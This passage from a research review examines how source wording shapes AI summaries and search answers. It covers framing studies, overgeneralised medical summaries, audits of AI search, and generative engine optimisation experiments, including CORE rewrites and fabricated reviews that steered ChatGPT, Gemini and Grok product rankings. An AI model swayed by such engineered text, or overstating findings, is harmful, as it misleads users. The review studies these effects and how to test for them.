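| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reviews | 11.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reviews | 9.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Reviews | 9.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Reviews | 28.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Interviews | 13.1 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Interviews | 12.2 | 9.7 | 0.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Interviews | 11.2 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 21.9 |
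| Phi-3-mini | Interviews | 15.5 | 9.9 | 0.8 | 26.2 |

In the reviews, most changes were towards neutral, usually from positive. In the interviews, changes away from neutral were almost as common as changes towards it, and most of those were from neutral to negative. The models therefore did not consistently make the framing more neutral. The direction also depends on the mix of sources, since few summaries can move away from neutral when few of the sources are neutral.

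Labelling errors could account for many of the changes. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 reviews, 92 percent matched. If it made independent errors on 8 percent of texts, it would give different labels to a review and a summary with the same tone about 15 percent of the time, which is roughly the rate for three of the four models. Labelling errors probably cause fewer changes than that, because GPT-4o mini is likely to mislabel a review and its summary in the same way, and because star ratings don't always match what people write. Only Phi-3-mini's rate for reviews is clearly too high to be explained by labelling errors. The check did not cover interviews, whose tone may be harder to judge.

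In one of their examples, a customer praised a Samsung tablet's apps and low price, complained about its storage, battery and speakers, and concluded, "I am returning the tablet." GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, which counted as a change of framing. But the customer also wrote of being disappointed, so the review was arguably negative too, in which case the summary kept its framing.

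Framing in Entman's sense also covers more than sentiment. A summary that changed the customer's main complaint from storage to battery life would shift the emphasis but have the same sentiment label.

Prompting the models to avoid framing bias and preserve the original sentiment lowered Phi-3-mini's rate for reviews from 34.5 to 25.5 percent but raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 14.9 to 24.0 percent.

The position of a fact in the source may also affect how much a summary emphasizes it. Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and compared each third's vector with the summary's. In 4.0 to 7.6 percent of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the first third than to the middle one. But a review's opening often names the product and gives the verdict, so even a balanced summary might resemble it most.

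### Why an unchanged label proves little

For most models, about 85 percent of review summaries kept the label of the source. This doesn't show that the models picked up the reviewers' wording. A customer whose tablet broke in a week will probably report the faults in angry words, but a model that ignored the anger and listed the faults would still produce a negative summary.

Facts and framing vary together in almost all natural text, so comparing a summary with its source can't separate their effects. Measuring framing carry-over, the extent to which a change in a passage's framing appears in the answer, requires two sources with the same facts and different framing. The comparison of summaries of spun cancer abstracts came closer, but the two versions of those abstracts also reported different facts.

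### Framed summaries of BBC news

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) counted how many of 15,499 summaries of BBC News articles contained any framing. The summaries came from 27 systems, from early models such as BART and GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning that it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation, for example by using loaded words, assigning blame or leaving something out. A linguistics expert labelled 320 of the summaries as a check.

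Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often had higher framing rates than the human-written summaries of the same articles. For political news, the human rate was about 53 percent, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded it. For health and science, the human rate was 31 percent, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Smaller models often scored below the human rate, though Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that many of these models' summaries were too poor to convey a frame. Models fine-tuned on this BBC collection had rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions.

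The models' votes agreed with the expert's labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the vote and the expert each called half the summaries framed, pₑ would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean that they agreed on about 80 percent of the summaries. The vote would be wrong by the expert's standard on about one summary in five.

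A score of 0.61 is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of summaries, as long as errors are equally common for every system. The labels are too unreliable to establish that a particular summary is framed. Comparing models with human writers needs more caution, because the expert checked only model-written summaries. If the voting models were more likely to label fluent machine text as framed, the machines' rates would be too high. The score also doesn't measure how well people agree about framing, because one expert did the labelling and consulted a second only when in doubt.

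The expert considered 77.8 percent of the summaries that the models labeled as framed to be framed, and 16.3 percent of the others. To correct for the models' errors, Pastorino and Moosavi counted each summary in the first group as 0.778 and each in the second as 0.163. A system's corrected rate must therefore fall between 16.3 and 77.8 percent, and differences between systems shrink by almost two-fifths. For example, the corrected human rate of 31 percent in health and science means that the models labeled about 24 percent of those summaries as framed.

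Length may explain some of the gap between models and people. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, while the human summaries in this collection are single sentences. The correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19), but a longer summary has more room for an interpretation.

The study also can't show whether a model added a slant or kept one from the source, because nobody labelled the articles for slant. A human summary of one BBC story said that research had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". The model left out the research and the kinds of animal, which were the actual news. It may also have introduced the idea of a scandal, unless the BBC article used that word.

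### Do newer models neutralise political slant?

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 political news articles, labelled left, centre or right in equal numbers, and asked nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, to summarise each one faithfully in about 100 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the politics of each summary. Its label matched the article's only 38 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and it labelled most of the mismatched summaries "centre".

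Kennedy and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards the centre and suggest safety training as a possible cause. But the judge labelled the original articles almost as poorly. In a separate test on 12,000 of them, Gemini 3 Pro tended to label articles centrist, and its kappa with the published labels was 0.205, or about 47 percent agreement if the three labels are equally common. The faithful summaries scored only 3 to 9 points lower, so they may have lost little of the slant that this judge could detect.

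The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, could recognise a strong slant. When the prompt asked for a left-wing summary, the judge labelled 95 percent of Grok 4's summaries and 89 percent of GPT-5's as left. When the prompt asked for a right-wing summary, the judge labelled 83 and 61 percent as right. So the models' faithful summaries were at least much less partisan than the slanted ones they wrote on request. The experiment doesn't show how much less partisan they were than the articles.

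### Findings that grow broader

A summary can change a study's meaning while keeping its tone. In one trial, weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the placebo comparison and the length of the trial.

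The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broad claim:

- **Generic:** the claim covers a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present tense:** the summary reports what a treatment does, while the paper reported what it did in the trial.
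- **Action-guiding:** the claim recommends something, such as prescribing a treatment.

Two experts coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know which were summaries, coded 100 of them. Their agreement was much higher than in *Frame In, Frame Out*, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95, probably because tense and grammar are easier to identify than an interpretation.

The table gives the share of texts with at least one broad claim, for 100 medical abstracts. The second column is for a plain request to summarise, and the third for a prompt that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

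| Text | Plain request (%) | Request for accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. The recommendation is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was twice that of the abstracts (p = 0.064).

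They also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad claim were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. Summaries by press officers and journalists might have set a lower standard for comparison.

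How serious this is depends on the kind of claim. The paper breaks the results down by type for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries the paper counts as newly overgeneralised equals the number that switched from past to present tense, so the headline figures may largely reflect tense. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" does widen a claim, but many readers would hardly notice. New recommendations, which could do more harm, appeared in only 0.5 to 5 percent of those summaries. The breakdown doesn't cover the newer models, which had some of the highest rates.

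No direct replication appears to have been published. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret generic claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A patient may therefore read such a sentence as a broader claim than a scientist would.

Ordinary accuracy checks can miss this kind of change. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators compared 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions with the papers and judged 91.7 percent fully supported and none unsupported. This is compatible with Peters and Chin-Yee's result, because even a 26-week trial gives some support to the claim that a drug works. A summary that matches its abstract perfectly can also overstate the paper if the abstract does, a pattern Thelwall found in most fields.

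### Measuring copied words

Copying is the easiest of the four outcomes to measure. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, used two measures for answers based on retrieved text:

coverage = (1/|A|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|A|) Σ |f|²

Here |A| is the length of the answer and |f| is the length of each fragment that also appears in the source. Coverage is the share of the answer that is copied, and density is higher when the copied fragments are longer. A ten-word answer copied in one piece has a coverage of 1 and a density of 10. If it is copied in two five-word pieces from different places, the coverage is still 1 but the density is 5.

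Public search tools have copied a good deal of their sources' wording. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) compared statements by four tools with the sentences that supported them on the cited pages. It used BLEU, which measures shared sequences of words and gives identical texts a score of 100. The average was 31.3, ranging from 22.3 for Perplexity to 44.1 for Bing Chat. The scores cover only statements that the cited page at least partly supported, and two of the tools, Bing Chat and NeevaAI, belong to an early generation of AI search. The query's wording also mattered. When the researchers entered the titles of WikiHow articles, the tools largely copied or paraphrased those articles, so the researchers reworded the titles as keywords.

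Some systems are designed to copy from their sources to improve accuracy. *EvidenT* (2026) describes an assistant for companies that filters out text its sources don't support. Almost every ten-word sequence in its answers also appears in the cited document. Long and colleagues compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements.

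They then trained Llama 3 8B to copy more. On a test with deliberately false passages, it gave the passage's answer 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for the best rival method. They count this as a success because the model was supposed to follow the text, but they warn that copying can repeat a source's bias or errors. For example, a model that copies the word "slashed" represents the article accurately but also repeats its slant.

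A high overlap doesn't show that an answer has kept the slant, however. These are the scores for the four lartovane sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Outcome | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the source's words | 1.00 | 14.0 |
| Neutralises the slant | 0.93 | 10.4 |
| Adds a slant of its own | 0.87 | 9.7 |
| Keeps the slant in new words | 0.36 | 0.5 |

The sentence that keeps the slant but changes the wording scores by far the lowest, while the one that belittles the drug scores nearly as high as the neutral one. Framing can depend on a single word, and these measures give "slashed" no more weight than "from".

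Low overlap also doesn't show whether a text has the facts right. *Project Alexandria* (2025) had models rewrite scientific abstracts as structured facts. Gemini 1.5 Flash's versions shared less than 3 percent of their five-word sequences with the originals but preserved the key information. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), two correct answers to the same question scored only 0.06 out of 1 for shared word pairs, so overlap couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

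### From summaries to answers

Framing could matter more or less in question answering than in summarising. A summariser usually has one document and has to cover all of it. In RAG, the question determines which parts matter, and the passages may slant in different directions. If someone asks for the risk of stroke with lartovane, "1 in 1,000" is a complete answer and doesn't need a loaded word like "slashed". If they ask for an explanation of whether the drug is worth taking, the answer is closer to a summary, and the passage's tone could affect both its wording and its conclusion.

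Overgeneralising could well be worse when models answer questions than when they summarise. "Does dulaglutide work in young people?" is already a generic question in the present tense, and the natural reply is "yes", with no mention of the doses or the 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for summaries, so their rates can't be applied to such questions.

The comparisons also don't show where an answer's slant comes from. Suppose a model reads the "slashed" article and writes that lartovane slashed the risk of stroke. It may have taken the word from the article, or it may describe every halved risk that way. Giving it the same article with "lowered" in place of "slashed" would help distinguish the two. The slant came from the article if the model consistently switched to "lowered" over repeated runs, and from the model itself if it still wrote "slashed".

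## Audits of AI search and experiments with rewritten web pages

An experimenter who controls what a model reads can easily change the wording of a passage, for example by replacing "slashed" with "lowered". Public AI search products, however, select their own passages, and outsiders usually see only the answer and its links. Some researchers audit these products by sending them many questions and comparing the answers and sources. Others rewrite web pages and measure whether the pages become more prominent in the answers.

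### Hedging with and without search

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The answers came from GPT-4o mini without search, the same model with web search, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The researchers then counted words using LIWC, a standard text-analysis dictionary. Its tentative words include "maybe" and "perhaps", and its certainty words include "always" and "never".

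| | GPT-4o mini without search | GPT-4o mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words (% of all words) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Certainty words (% of all words) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Certainty words per 100 tentative words | 39 | 49 | 49 |
| Average length (words) | 87 | 140 | 83 |

Tentative words were 40 percent less common in GPT-4o mini's answers with search, and 60 percent less common in AI Overviews, than in the answers without search. Certainty words were also less common, by 30 and 50 percent respectively, although the paper's abstract describes confidence language as preserved.

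The answers with search were also longer. GPT-4o mini's typical answer contained roughly two tentative words both without search (2.5 percent of 87 words) and with it (1.5 percent of 140 words).

The figure for AI Overviews may have a more serious problem, because the averages may include queries that had no Overview. Google produced an Overview for only 57.8 percent of the queries, yet the paper counts 33,000 answers, three for every query. If the missing Overviews were counted as blanks, every kind of word would look about 42 percent rarer than it was. Compared with GPT-4o mini's answers with search, positive emotion words were 43 percent rarer in Overviews, causal words 39 percent and tentative words 33 percent. The gap in tentative words was also largest in technology and travel, where about 32 percent of queries had an Overview, and close to zero in business, history and education, where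 74 to 84 percent did. Google may write differently on those topics. But if blanks explain the gap, the true rate of tentative words in Overviews was about 1.7 percent, close to GPT-4o mini's rate with search.

Huang and colleagues conclude that AI search presents information with less hedging than its sources warrant. Their study can't show this, because it compares answers written with search to answers written from memory. A model that has just found a page with someone's date of birth has less reason to write "probably". To show that the systems drop justified hedges, the study would have had to compare the answers with their sources and check whether the answers kept words like "may".

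The paper describes its study as correlational. For GPT-4o mini, the study comes close to an experiment on search as a whole, since the model and questions were the same with search on and off. But turning on search adds passages, lengthens the answer and may add hidden instructions, and any of these could reduce hedging. AI Overviews also use a different model.

### Matching statements to their sources

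The audit also measured how well each cited page supported the answer. For 1,100 queries per system, GPT-4o mini split the answers into single factual statements, about 16 per answer. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and cut them into chunks of about 100 words. Another model estimated the probability that a chunk implied a statement. Averaging these results gave each source k a support score pₖ, which they compared with the average p̄ for all the sources of the same answer:

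difference = pₖ − p̄

If three sources score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the differences are +10, 0 and −10 points. The table shows the average difference for several kinds of source.

| Source | GPT-4o mini with search (points) | AI Overviews (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |

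Huang and colleagues call the sources with negative scores under-represented, which is misleading for short pages. A 150-word page has room for only a few facts, so it can't support most of a 16-statement answer even if the system used everything on it. The method also credits a page with any statement the page supports, including statements that the system took from another page.

The researchers suggest that AI Overviews filter out negative content. Another possibility is that many of the negative pages were forum posts, which tend to be short and opinionated. Social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below average in AI Overviews. Because the study tested each attribute separately, the same Reddit threads could have lowered the scores for short, negative and highly subjective sources.

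These scores are also a poor measure of framing. An angrily worded page would score as fully represented if an answer restated all its facts calmly.

### Different products choose different sources

The same question asked in different products will usually get answers based on different pages. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. The overlap in sources (shared pages divided by distinct pages) was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 0.16 between Gemini and Google results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. With about nine pages in each list, AI Overviews and Gemini, both made by Google, shared roughly two.

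The sources that search systems return vary partly by chance. Two runs of the same queries had a source overlap of 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Cosmetic edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", changed the sources of AI Overviews more than rerunning it did. On a measure that gives more weight to highly ranked pages, similarity was 0.69 between reruns but 0.49 between the original and edited queries. The more the sources differed after an edit, the more the answers' wording differed too (a correlation of 0.62).

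Some differences in which sites AI search cites come from the sites' crawler settings rather than the content of their pages. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, Nature and the New York Times, that appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google Search and AI Overviews. All of them block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that controls whether Gemini may use a site's content.

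Systems also differ in the kinds of sources they cite. In *Answer Bubbles*, social media and forums made up 0.1 percent of the sites cited by GPT-4o mini and 8.5 percent of those cited by AI Overviews. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3 percent and 10.3 percent, respectively.

Audits need to give more than a product's name to identify the system they tested. Zhang, He and Yao (2026) report in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* that Perplexity cited an average of 16.4 sources per question, compared with 12.1 for Google and 6.9 for ChatGPT. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet to the companies' APIs every day for 90 days. Perplexity's Sonar model cited nothing in 96 percent of answers, while ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer and Gemini about ten. The two studies used different questions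 and models, so neither result describes Perplexity in general.

### The first experiments with rewritten pages

Website owners want AI search to cite their pages, and an industry has grown up to advise them. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, named the practice generative engine optimisation. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results and had a model rewrite one of them in one of nine ways. They measured the visibility of source c as

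visibility(c) = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|) / Σ |s|

The upper sum covers the sentences that cite c, and the lower sum covers the whole answer. |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its position, and |S| is the number of sentences. Earlier sentences count for more. The scores were then scaled to add up to 100 across the five sources.

An unaltered page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%, which is the source of the often-repeated claim that optimisation can boost visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised it to 25.2, making the prose more fluent raised it to 24.7, and simplifying the language raised it to 22.0. Repeating the question's keywords lowered it to 17.7. A more authoritative tone gave 21.3, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement.

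The two most successful rewrites added material, so they tested more than wording. The rewriting model may also have invented some of the quotations and statistics. The fluency result is more relevant to wording alone, although nobody checked that those rewrites were strict paraphrases.

One page correctly said that the Jacksonville Jaguars had never reached the Super Bowl. The authoritative version still said so, but called the team's record "a testament to their prowess and determination". The page's visibility rose by 89 percent, which means the AI-generated answer devoted more of its text to the page. The increase doesn't show whether the answer also praised the team.

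In a smaller test on Perplexity, adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that the researchers uploaded the texts as files for this test. Perplexity therefore didn't have to find the pages.

### Later benchmarks dispute the gains

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 1,900 queries. Roughly three-fifths of the queries were about products, and the rest were questions about the web, news and debates. The study measured how many places a page moved up in the answer's order of citations after it was rewritten. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a significant gain, and none of those involved question answering. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewrite gave a significant gain.

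Moving an unaltered page to the top of the model's input raised its citation much more than rewriting the page did. For shopping queries, the citation moved up 2.77 places, compared with 0.36 for the best rewrite. For web questions, it moved up 0.87 places, compared with 0.10.

The small averages hide many individual changes, as they did when researchers paraphrased retrieved pages. The best rewrite for shopping, which put a summary at the top of each page, moved 26.2 percent of pages up and 12.8 percent down. Some of these moves may be due to chance, because the models ran on their default settings, which let results vary randomly between runs.

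Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the original study to its metric, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it earlier. The original study's position-adjusted scores rose for eight of the nine rewrites, although Puerto and colleagues say they show a general decrease and therefore don't conflict with their own results. Adjusting for position reduced the gain from quotations only slightly, from 8.3 to 7.9 points. The two studies' metrics measure different things, but their models and rewriting instructions also differed, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

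A site's measured share of citations also varies randomly. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that confidence intervals for this share were commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide for SearchGPT, and criticised the original study by Aggarwal and colleagues for reporting no intervals. That study averaged its results over about 1,000 questions and five runs, which should have removed much of the noise. The problem is most serious for a site owner who compares only a few answers before and after a rewrite.

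Both benchmarks also guaranteed that the model would see the rewritten page. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this fixed set of pages as the standard design. On the open web, Martinez points out, the chance of a citation is a product:

P(cited) = P(search runs) · P(retrieved | search runs) · P(cited | retrieved)

Suppose a search always runs, and a rewrite raises the chance that a retrieved page is cited from 30 to 36 percent but lowers its chance of being retrieved from 50 to 40 percent. The overall chance of a citation falls from 15 to 14.4 percent. Martinez reports a similar pattern in SAGEO Arena, a benchmark of 171,003 documents that includes the search step. Rewriting only the body text reduced pages' presence in the top 20 search results by about 9 percent and their final citations by 6 percent.

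Chen and Koudas's comparison of real pages also gives little support to popular advice. Across all websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1 percent more citations. Among pages of the same website, they received 3.4 percent fewer, but this difference was not significant. Well-cited websites use these blocks more often, which makes the blocks look effective. Pages whose titles closely matched a question received more citations than others on the same site, which fits the laboratory finding that models favour text relevant to the question.

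### Rewritten products on the live web

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, came closer to testing wording in current products. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product for each, with identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One version kept the original description and customer reviews. They rewrote each of the other five using a different optimisation method. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the web addresses and asked them to rank the six versions. They also gave some models the text directly.

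The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises the text until a model ranks the product higher. If wording had no effect, each version would come first about 17 percent of the time.

| System | Original ranked first (%) | CORE version ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-6 | 2.5 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 10.0 | 66.3 |
| Grok, Expert mode | 0.0 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the text directly | 44.9 | 2.6 |

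The effects on these recent models are large, and Claude's result shows that they can go in opposite directions. ChatGPT's result may be inflated, because the researchers had used its earlier rankings of the same products to improve CORE's text. That reuse can't directly explain the results for Gemini and Grok.

Gemini's rankings were also unstable. With equal prices and the pages in random order, it ranked CORE's version first for 82.5 percent of brands. In two fixed orders, it did so for 23.8 percent with CORE's page last and 28.8 percent with it first. The position of CORE's page can't explain why both figures were so much lower. Something else may have changed between the runs, but Kong and colleagues repeated an identical test only on ChatGPT.

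The six versions gave the same specifications but were not strict paraphrases. All 80 descriptions from a method that adds statistics contained unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". An automatic check of the numbers flagged only one of CORE's descriptions, but it did not cover the reviews, which CORE had also rewritten. A shopper would reasonably treat seven enthusiastic reviews as evidence of quality, and a model has no way to detect that an optimiser wrote them.

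### Citation, wording and point of view

An answer can cite a page without using its words or agreeing with it. For example, a web page might contain the sentence "Lartovane slashes the risk of stroke and everyone over 50 should take it."

| Answer | Cites the page | Uses its wording | Adopts its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lartovane is a drug for preventing strokes," with a link | Yes | No | No |
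| "One site claims that lartovane 'slashes' the risk of stroke, but the trial found a fall of only 1 in 1,000," with a link | Yes | Yes | No |
| "People over 50 would be wise to take lartovane," with a link | Yes | No | Yes |
| "People over 50 would be wise to take lartovane," without a link | No | No | Yes |

Counting citations doesn't distinguish among the first three answers, and it misses the fourth. Even the fourth answer may not have been influenced by the page, because the model could have given the same answer without it. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46 percent of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user hadn't named had no support from any cited page.

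Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much an answer draws on each page. Just over half of their influence score depends on how often, how early and in how many paragraphs the answer cites the page. The rest depends on the words and phrases the answer shares with the page. ChatGPT cited fewer pages but appeared to use each one more, with an average score of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for both Google and Perplexity. Part of the gap probably arises because an answer with 16 sources can't cite each of them in every paragraph. The second answer in the table would also score well, even though it rejects the page's claim.

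Chinese products show a similar contrast. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) classed 22.3 percent of Doubao's citations as deep use of the cited page, compared with 7.8 percent of Tencent Yuanbao's.

A source can be cited without shaping the answer. Grossman and colleagues found that an AI Overview named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match hours before it took place. The Overview cited several sources, but the answer came from the only one that said Paul had won, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

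### Why an audit can't isolate wording

Audits cover things that most laboratory experiments leave out, such as real pages, current products and searches that return nothing useful. They can also measure how often a product answers a debate question with a yes or no without being told to, which a laboratory test that demands one of those answers can't. In Grossman and colleagues' audit, 33.4 percent of AI Overviews on debate questions opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemini's answers.

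To attribute a difference between answers to wording, however, a researcher has to know what the model read, and the links in an answer show only part of that. When Chen and Koudas sent their questions again through an interface that lists the retrieved pages, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. The uncited pages could also have influenced the answers. Even the full list doesn't show which parts of each page reached the model.

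The retrieved pages also vary between runs. ChatGPT writes new search queries for every answer, and only 15 percent of its cited pages overlapped between two runs on the same day. If a publisher replaced "slashed" with "lowered" and the next answer sounded calmer, the cause might be the new wording or a different set of retrieved pages.

Chen and Koudas also found that how often ChatGPT's search retrieved a page, and how highly it ranked the page, explained 32 percent of the variation in citations between pages of the same website. The page's own features explained 2.8 percent. That smaller figure doesn't capture the full effect of wording, because wording also helps determine what the search retrieves, and the features were mostly crude ones such as length, headings and similarity to the questions. Citation counts also don't show whether a page's wording changed the answer.

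In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that on questions about subjects such as health and money, AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. In earlier laboratory tests, some older models favoured machine-written passages that address the question directly. The same preference might explain the audit's result, but this is hard to confirm from outside the system because AI-generated pages may also differ from the others in topic, age or completeness.

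Kong and colleagues avoided some of these problems by writing the pages themselves and supplying their addresses, which removed the ordinary search step from the test. ChatGPT ranked CORE's version first for 76.3 percent of brands, but this fell to 46.3 percent when they gave it only the address of a page listing all six products and left it to open the individual pages.

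## How to test a system for sensitivity to wording

The people who run a RAG system, unlike outside auditors, control what the model reads, so they can change one passage and keep everything else the same. This table lists the steps of such a test and the error each step prevents.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the facts and record the closed-book answers | The model answers from memory, so wording seems harmless |
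| 2. Have several writers produce matched versions | One writer's habits look like an effect of rewording in general |
| 3. Check that each version implies the other | A lost or added detail looks like an effect of wording |
| 4. Fix the other passages and their order | Different search results change the answer |
| 5. Run every version several times | Chance variation looks like an effect of wording |
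| 6. Score the answers without knowing the version | The scorer's expectations influence the result |
| 7. Compare the versions question by question | Differences in difficulty between questions hide the effect |

### Choosing facts and writing versions

The questions should resemble those users ask, and the tester should choose them before seeing any answers. Each question needs a passage that contains its answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a test of tampered passages, included the question "How many escalators does Burj Khalifa have?", which no passage in its index answered. Of its 49 questions, 12 were repeats, so the study calculated its margins of error from the 37 distinct questions. For the same reason, ten paraphrases of one passage are not ten independent tests.

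That study also ran its questions with no passages and with irrelevant ones, and both controls are useful here. The tester should either report separately any questions that the model answers correctly without a passage or use invented facts, like the lartovane trial.

At least two models, and ideally a person too, should write the new versions. If a single model writes them all and tends to simplify, the test measures the effect of simplification. The versions should also change similar amounts of text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase 100 patient descriptions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered whether each patient could manage at home. When about 5 percent of the tokens changed, 6 percent of its answers flipped, compared with 14 percent when 60 percent of the tokens changed.

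### Checking equivalence in both directions

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a strict check for paraphrased questions, and the same check would suit passages. One model wrote the paraphrases, and two others had to agree that each kept the meaning "without adding or removing constraints or changing sentiment". An entailment model then scored whether the original implied the paraphrase and vice versa, and both scores had to exceed 0.75.

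Checking that the new version implies the original catches lost details, such as the two risks missing from "Lartovane halved adults' risk of stroke". Checking the reverse catches additions, such as a claim that the drug is safe.

Software can overlook a small word such as "may", so the tester should list each passage's details, including numbers, dates, conditions and hedges, before anyone rewrites it. A person should then look for those details in a sample of the new versions. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people checked about 1,250 pairs of paraphrased questions.

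A tester who inspects only the pairs where the answer changed, and discards the faulty ones, will underestimate the flip rate, because faulty pairs with unchanged answers remain in the total. Reviewing the largest changes is still a good way to find faults, and *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) did this with the 60 examples in each benchmark whose rewriting had changed performance most. When a version has lost a detail, the tester can restore it in the new wording and run the question again. If the answer recovers consistently, the omission probably caused the flip.

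### Running the test and scoring the answers

The tester puts each version of the passage directly into the model's input, in the same position and with the same title and neighbouring passages. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) retrieved all the evidence before generating any answers and reused the same text in every run. Testing whether the search still finds a reworded passage is a separate experiment.

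Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), rounding in parallel calculations and how a server groups requests can still change the result. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that between 0.7 and 2.7 percent of items ever flipped on reruns at temperature 0, depending on the model service. Its items tested the use of software tools, so a RAG system needs its own measurement.

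The tester should run every version at least twice, at the settings real users get, and alternate between versions in case the provider changes something partway through. The tester should keep refusals and "I don't know" answers, since replacing them would make the system look more stable than it is.

Whoever scores the answers, whether a person or a model, should not know which version of the passage produced them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o's choice between two responses shifted by 18 percentage points when the researchers swapped the labels "expert" and "unknown". Judges rarely mentioned such labels in their explanations, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias.

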